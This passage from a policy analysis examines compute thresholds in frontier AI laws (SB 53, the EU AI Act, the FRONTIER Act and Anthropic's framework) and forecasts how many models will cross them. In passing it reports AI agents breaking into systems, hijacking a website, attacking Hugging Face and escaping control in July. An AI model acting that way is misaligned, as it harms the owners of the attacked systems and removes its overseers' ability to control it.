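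Even a complete absence of incident reports would prove little. Mission Local lists other cases outside SB 53's reporting rules, including break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May. If the law covers so few events, a company that reports nothing could be complying fully or hiding a reportable incident.

The standard for compliance is unsettled. In November, Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report wrote that California still had to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Whether a vague framework satisfies the law may depend on how much detail California decides to require.

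Outside investigators have provided the best evidence so far, but the companies set the terms of the investigations. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which should make it harder for a company to exclude periods that reflect badly on it.

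The European record is also short. The rules became enforceable for new models in August 2026, but Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that enforcement for models already on the market begins a year later. The Commission's first inquiries were still open in early December.

Until audits begin, employees are the most likely to know whether a company is following its framework. California's new protection against retaliation for reporting a violation covers only staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed that the company had never run the promised tests would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

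## Where to put the number, and who may change it

A compute threshold in a statute stays the same while AI development changes. Developers use more compute each year, so more models cross the threshold, including ordinary ones. They also find ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a growing number of dangerous models stay below it.

At the rental price used earlier, $20 million buys about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. If the computing a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the same budget will buy 10^26 operations in about five and a half years. A mid-sized company with an unremarkable model will then count as a frontier developer in California. If efficiency also keeps improving at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, developers will soon be able to match today's 10^26-operation models while staying far below the threshold.

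Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary models but also more dangerous ones, and lowering it would cover more of both. Legislators who pick a number are deciding whether they would rather exempt some dangerous models or regulate some ordinary ones. They have to revisit that decision every few years or delegate it.

### How many models will cross the threshold

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started with the total compute used for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate averages the 6.3-fold growth in past training compute with a separate forecast of 3.4-fold, giving the lower figure three times the weight.

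They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. The rest went to running models, experiments and other uses. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in parentheses.

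| End of year | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models crossing the European threshold each year also grows, from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028 by the median figures. By then, the models above the threshold would outnumber the staff of even a 100-person safety unit, the size the EU Code of Practice's drafters recommended.

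The simulation reproduced the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but Kumar and Manning had set their assumptions with data from the same period, so the match is weak evidence about the future. Counts from 2024 and early 2025 are a slightly better test. The simulation projected 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI's count had reached 30, including six models from the previous two months. If developers kept releasing three a month, the total would be about 55 at the end of 2025 and about 90 at the end of 2026. Both figures are above the simulation's medians but well within its ranges.

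The forecast for 10^26 FLOP is harder to check. Epoch AI counted only two models above that threshold in April 2025, and its database now has no compute estimate for about half of all notable models. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that outsiders have placed some models on the wrong side of the threshold. A current count could therefore match the forecast of 24 by luck.

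The number of models a law covers will differ from these totals. The database leaves out many less prominent models, which lowers the forecast, but it also includes models that companies offer only in other countries, such as China, which inflates the forecast for any one regulator.

### A threshold that follows the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, though the 90 percent ranges run from about 6 to 35. A narrower rule, covering models trained with at least about a third of the largest run's compute, would apply to six to eight a year.

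The highest current estimate of training compute is 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A relative threshold set at a tenth of that would be 9.4 × 10^25, so today it would cover almost the same models as the American threshold of 10^26. But if the largest run grows fourfold a year, it will reach about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in two years, and the relative threshold will rise to about 1.5 × 10^27, well above the American one. A company could then train a model with more compute than GPT-6 Astra used and be exempt under the relative threshold.

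With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a developer could by then match GPT-6 Astra's abilities with about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a quarter of the fixed American threshold and less than a fiftieth of the relative one, so neither would cover the developer's model.

A relative threshold therefore makes sense if the newest models are dangerous because nobody has experience with them, or if officials can examine only about 15 models a year, but it makes little sense if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability. Kumar and Manning likewise say the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier.

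Tying the threshold to the largest model also creates practical problems. It requires knowing how much compute that model took, which developers usually keep secret. One company could also release its competitors from the law by training a much larger model. If it used 10^28 FLOP, every rival below 10^27 would no longer be covered. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the reference model at the start of a period such as three months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP can take five months. The threshold could therefore change during training, and a company might start below it and finish above it, or the reverse. A legislature could avoid this by applying whichever threshold was in force when training began.

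An early version of California's SB 1047 worked in the other direction. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it also covered a model trained with less compute if the developer could expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. In principle, this corrects for better algorithms because the level of ability stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls. But by the estimate Kumar and Manning used, the largest model released in 2024 took only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that probably didn't exist.

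### Who may change the number

In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block. It can raise or lower the threshold in response to either kind of drift without a new law. The threshold is still the original 10^25.

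California's legislators considered a similar arrangement. In July 2025, SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, so that the law could keep up with technology (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, July 2025). According to a later analysis by the same committee (2025), the bill's supporters had removed this power by September to address opponents' concerns. They had also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

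It was reasonable to object to the attorney general's power, because the same official enforces the law and could have redrawn the definition before suing a company under it. The legislature could have met that objection by giving the power to another agency, but it kept the decision for itself. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year afterward, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The recommendations take effect only if legislators pass a bill.

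The department must favor definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A different fixed number would satisfy these criteria about as well as 10^26 does. A relative threshold would do worse on all three, because a company would need a competitor's secret total to work out its own status. A capability test would do worst on the second, because nobody can test a model before training it. The department will therefore probably recommend another compute figure or none at all.

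The department must also consult academics, companies and other interested groups, and consider similar thresholds used elsewhere. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of California's law allow. The stated goal is a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That might leave out some dangerous models, such as an old one that can still help someone make a toxin.

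LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, recommends purpose clauses, periodic reviews, and an official or agency with the information and expertise to update the definition well. California has the purpose clauses and periodic reviews. But section 22757.14 doesn't let the department demand compute totals from developers, so it may have to judge the threshold from the same unreliable estimates as everyone else.

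The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security use regulations to raise, but not lower, the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The bill directs this official to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, while considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute, but the official would have no power to lower it. The official could correct only the first kind of drift, in which the law covers too many ordinary models.

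The bill also needs a correction because its text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26" operations. Read literally, that is 260, which any foundation model exceeds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure, 10^26.

Two other bills with a threshold of 10^26 would leave changes to Congress. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have had the secretary of commerce recommend changes at least every two years. Under a bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

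| Law or bill | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Up or down |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney general | Attorney general | Not specified in the committee's analysis |
| SB 53 as enacted | Department of Technology, every year | Legislature | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary of commerce | Under secretary of commerce | Up only |
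| 2024 Senate bill | Secretary of commerce, at least every two years | Congress | Up or down |
| Energy Department bill | Secretary of energy | Congress | Up or down |

If lowering a threshold takes too long, the new figure can be out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose officials learn in January 2027 that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations are dangerous, and a legislature lowers the threshold to that figure two years later. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a developer could by then reach the same ability with about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is well below the new threshold.

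Fast procedures for changing the threshold give officials more discretion, and a company that has already reserved chips needs to know which rules will apply. The best compromise, which no American law adopts, is probably to let an agency raise or lower the threshold within limits set by the legislature, such as 10^24 and 10^27 operations, and to apply each change only to training runs that start after it.

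### California's two reviews

California has been conducting two reviews of its frontier law. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the emergency office. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, and it could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

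The recommendations in the governor's announcement don't give a new compute figure or change the definition of a frontier model. The announcement does say that "all AI companies" must follow the baseline standards. If legislators took that literally, the compute threshold would no longer decide who has basic safety duties, and even a five-person company with a homework app would have them. More likely, the phrase is loose and a bill would still need a threshold to determine who is covered.

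Section 22757.14 assigns the second review, which covers the definition, to the California Department of Technology. The department accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic disclosed that frontier models can take less than 10^26 FLOP. The department must still assess recent evidence, so it can consider both developments, but it would have no public comments on them.

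Legislators don't have to wait for the department's recommendations and could debate AB 1's threshold of 10^25 before reading its first report, which is due on January 1.

### The federal drafts and preemption

A federal law could make California's number irrelevant by preempting it, meaning that Congress would override state law on the subject. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed this in June in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but would cover a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a laboratory funded entirely by investors would be exempt however large its model.

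Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption would last three years. It would apply to state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's legislators presented their new bills in December.

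Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Obernolte's office describes it as part of the same framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees that day. If Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

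The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. In their summary, its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets and mention no end date. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws like the ones California has used against OpenAI.

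Supporters of preemption can argue that developers need one definition instead of several that may diverge. The FRONTIER Act is also stricter than the state laws in some respects. It would require reports of any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so it would cover an escape like the one in July if the model was above 10^26. But if states couldn't impose these duties and the federal official could only raise the threshold, only Congress could lower it. That is a serious weakness because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

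### Anthropic's proposal

Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a lower compute threshold combined with conditions on company size. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would apply federal duties only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

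A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. The framework opposes preemption unless Congress enacts a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposes. Even then, it would limit preemption to the functions the federal system covers.

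In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). AI safety advocates widely criticized the bill, and many called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that it would override state frontier laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Anthropic said the bill's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

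### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill for the opposite reason. He posted on October 17 that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, he added that 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the compute of the leading models and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

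Sacks would be right about a law whose only threshold was 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size costs about $12.5 million at the rental price used earlier, which many start-ups can afford, and it will cost less each year. But the framework's financial conditions exempt a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget, whatever model it trains. Sacks was criticizing the October bill, not the June framework. The spokesperson's statement suggests that the bill kept these conditions but doesn't prove that it did.

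The word "eventually" gives the objection some force even with the financial conditions in place. As computing gets cheaper, crossing 10^25 will become routine, and the financial conditions will almost entirely determine which companies have the full duties. More companies will meet those conditions as the AI industry grows. A software company that trained its own model and earned $600 million from AI products would have the full duties even if its model was years behind the frontier. The framework's scope provisions also don't define AI-derived revenue, which is hard to separate out when a company adds AI to a product it already sells. Still, companies of that size are a small part of Silicon Valley, and few people would call them start-ups.

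The compute threshold alone is a poor guide to which developers a rule would cover. The discussion of size tests used three invented developers: a bank with a weak model, a small laboratory with a dangerous one, and a software company that gave its model away. Anthropic's conditions would probably cover none of them, since none spends $1 billion a year on AI research or is likely to earn $500 million from AI. The FRONTIER Act has a compute threshold ten times higher, but it would cover the bank and the software company. Both would also count as large developers if they had kept the same budgets for three years, because the bill's minimum is $1 billion in total spending over 36 months.

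Anthropic's lower threshold would mainly affect efficient models from rich companies, including some of Anthropic's own. It would not cover a dangerous model from a small laboratory, because the conditions that answer most of Sacks's objection also exclude that model. This should worry people who want the law to cover models according to the danger they pose.

Part of this dispute is factual. Sacks's comparison with the leading models is about right, since the highest compute estimate is 94 times the proposed threshold. But some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a model isn't necessarily harmless because it used far less compute than the largest run. Officials could settle much of the rest by counting the companies that meet Anthropic's conditions and testing models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for dangerous abilities. They could also measure what compliance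 costs companies of different sizes. Sacks's claim that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies is plausible, but the remarks reported in October and November include no cost estimate for this proposal.

The other part is about who should bear the burden, which counting can't settle. If the law covers a company with $600 million in AI revenue and a harmless model, its owners and customers pay for evaluations that find nothing. Exempting a small company with a dangerous model helps the company grow but leaves the public bearing the risk. Both sides also have a financial interest in where the threshold is set, because Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than most of its competitors, and venture capitalists profit when start-ups have fewer duties.
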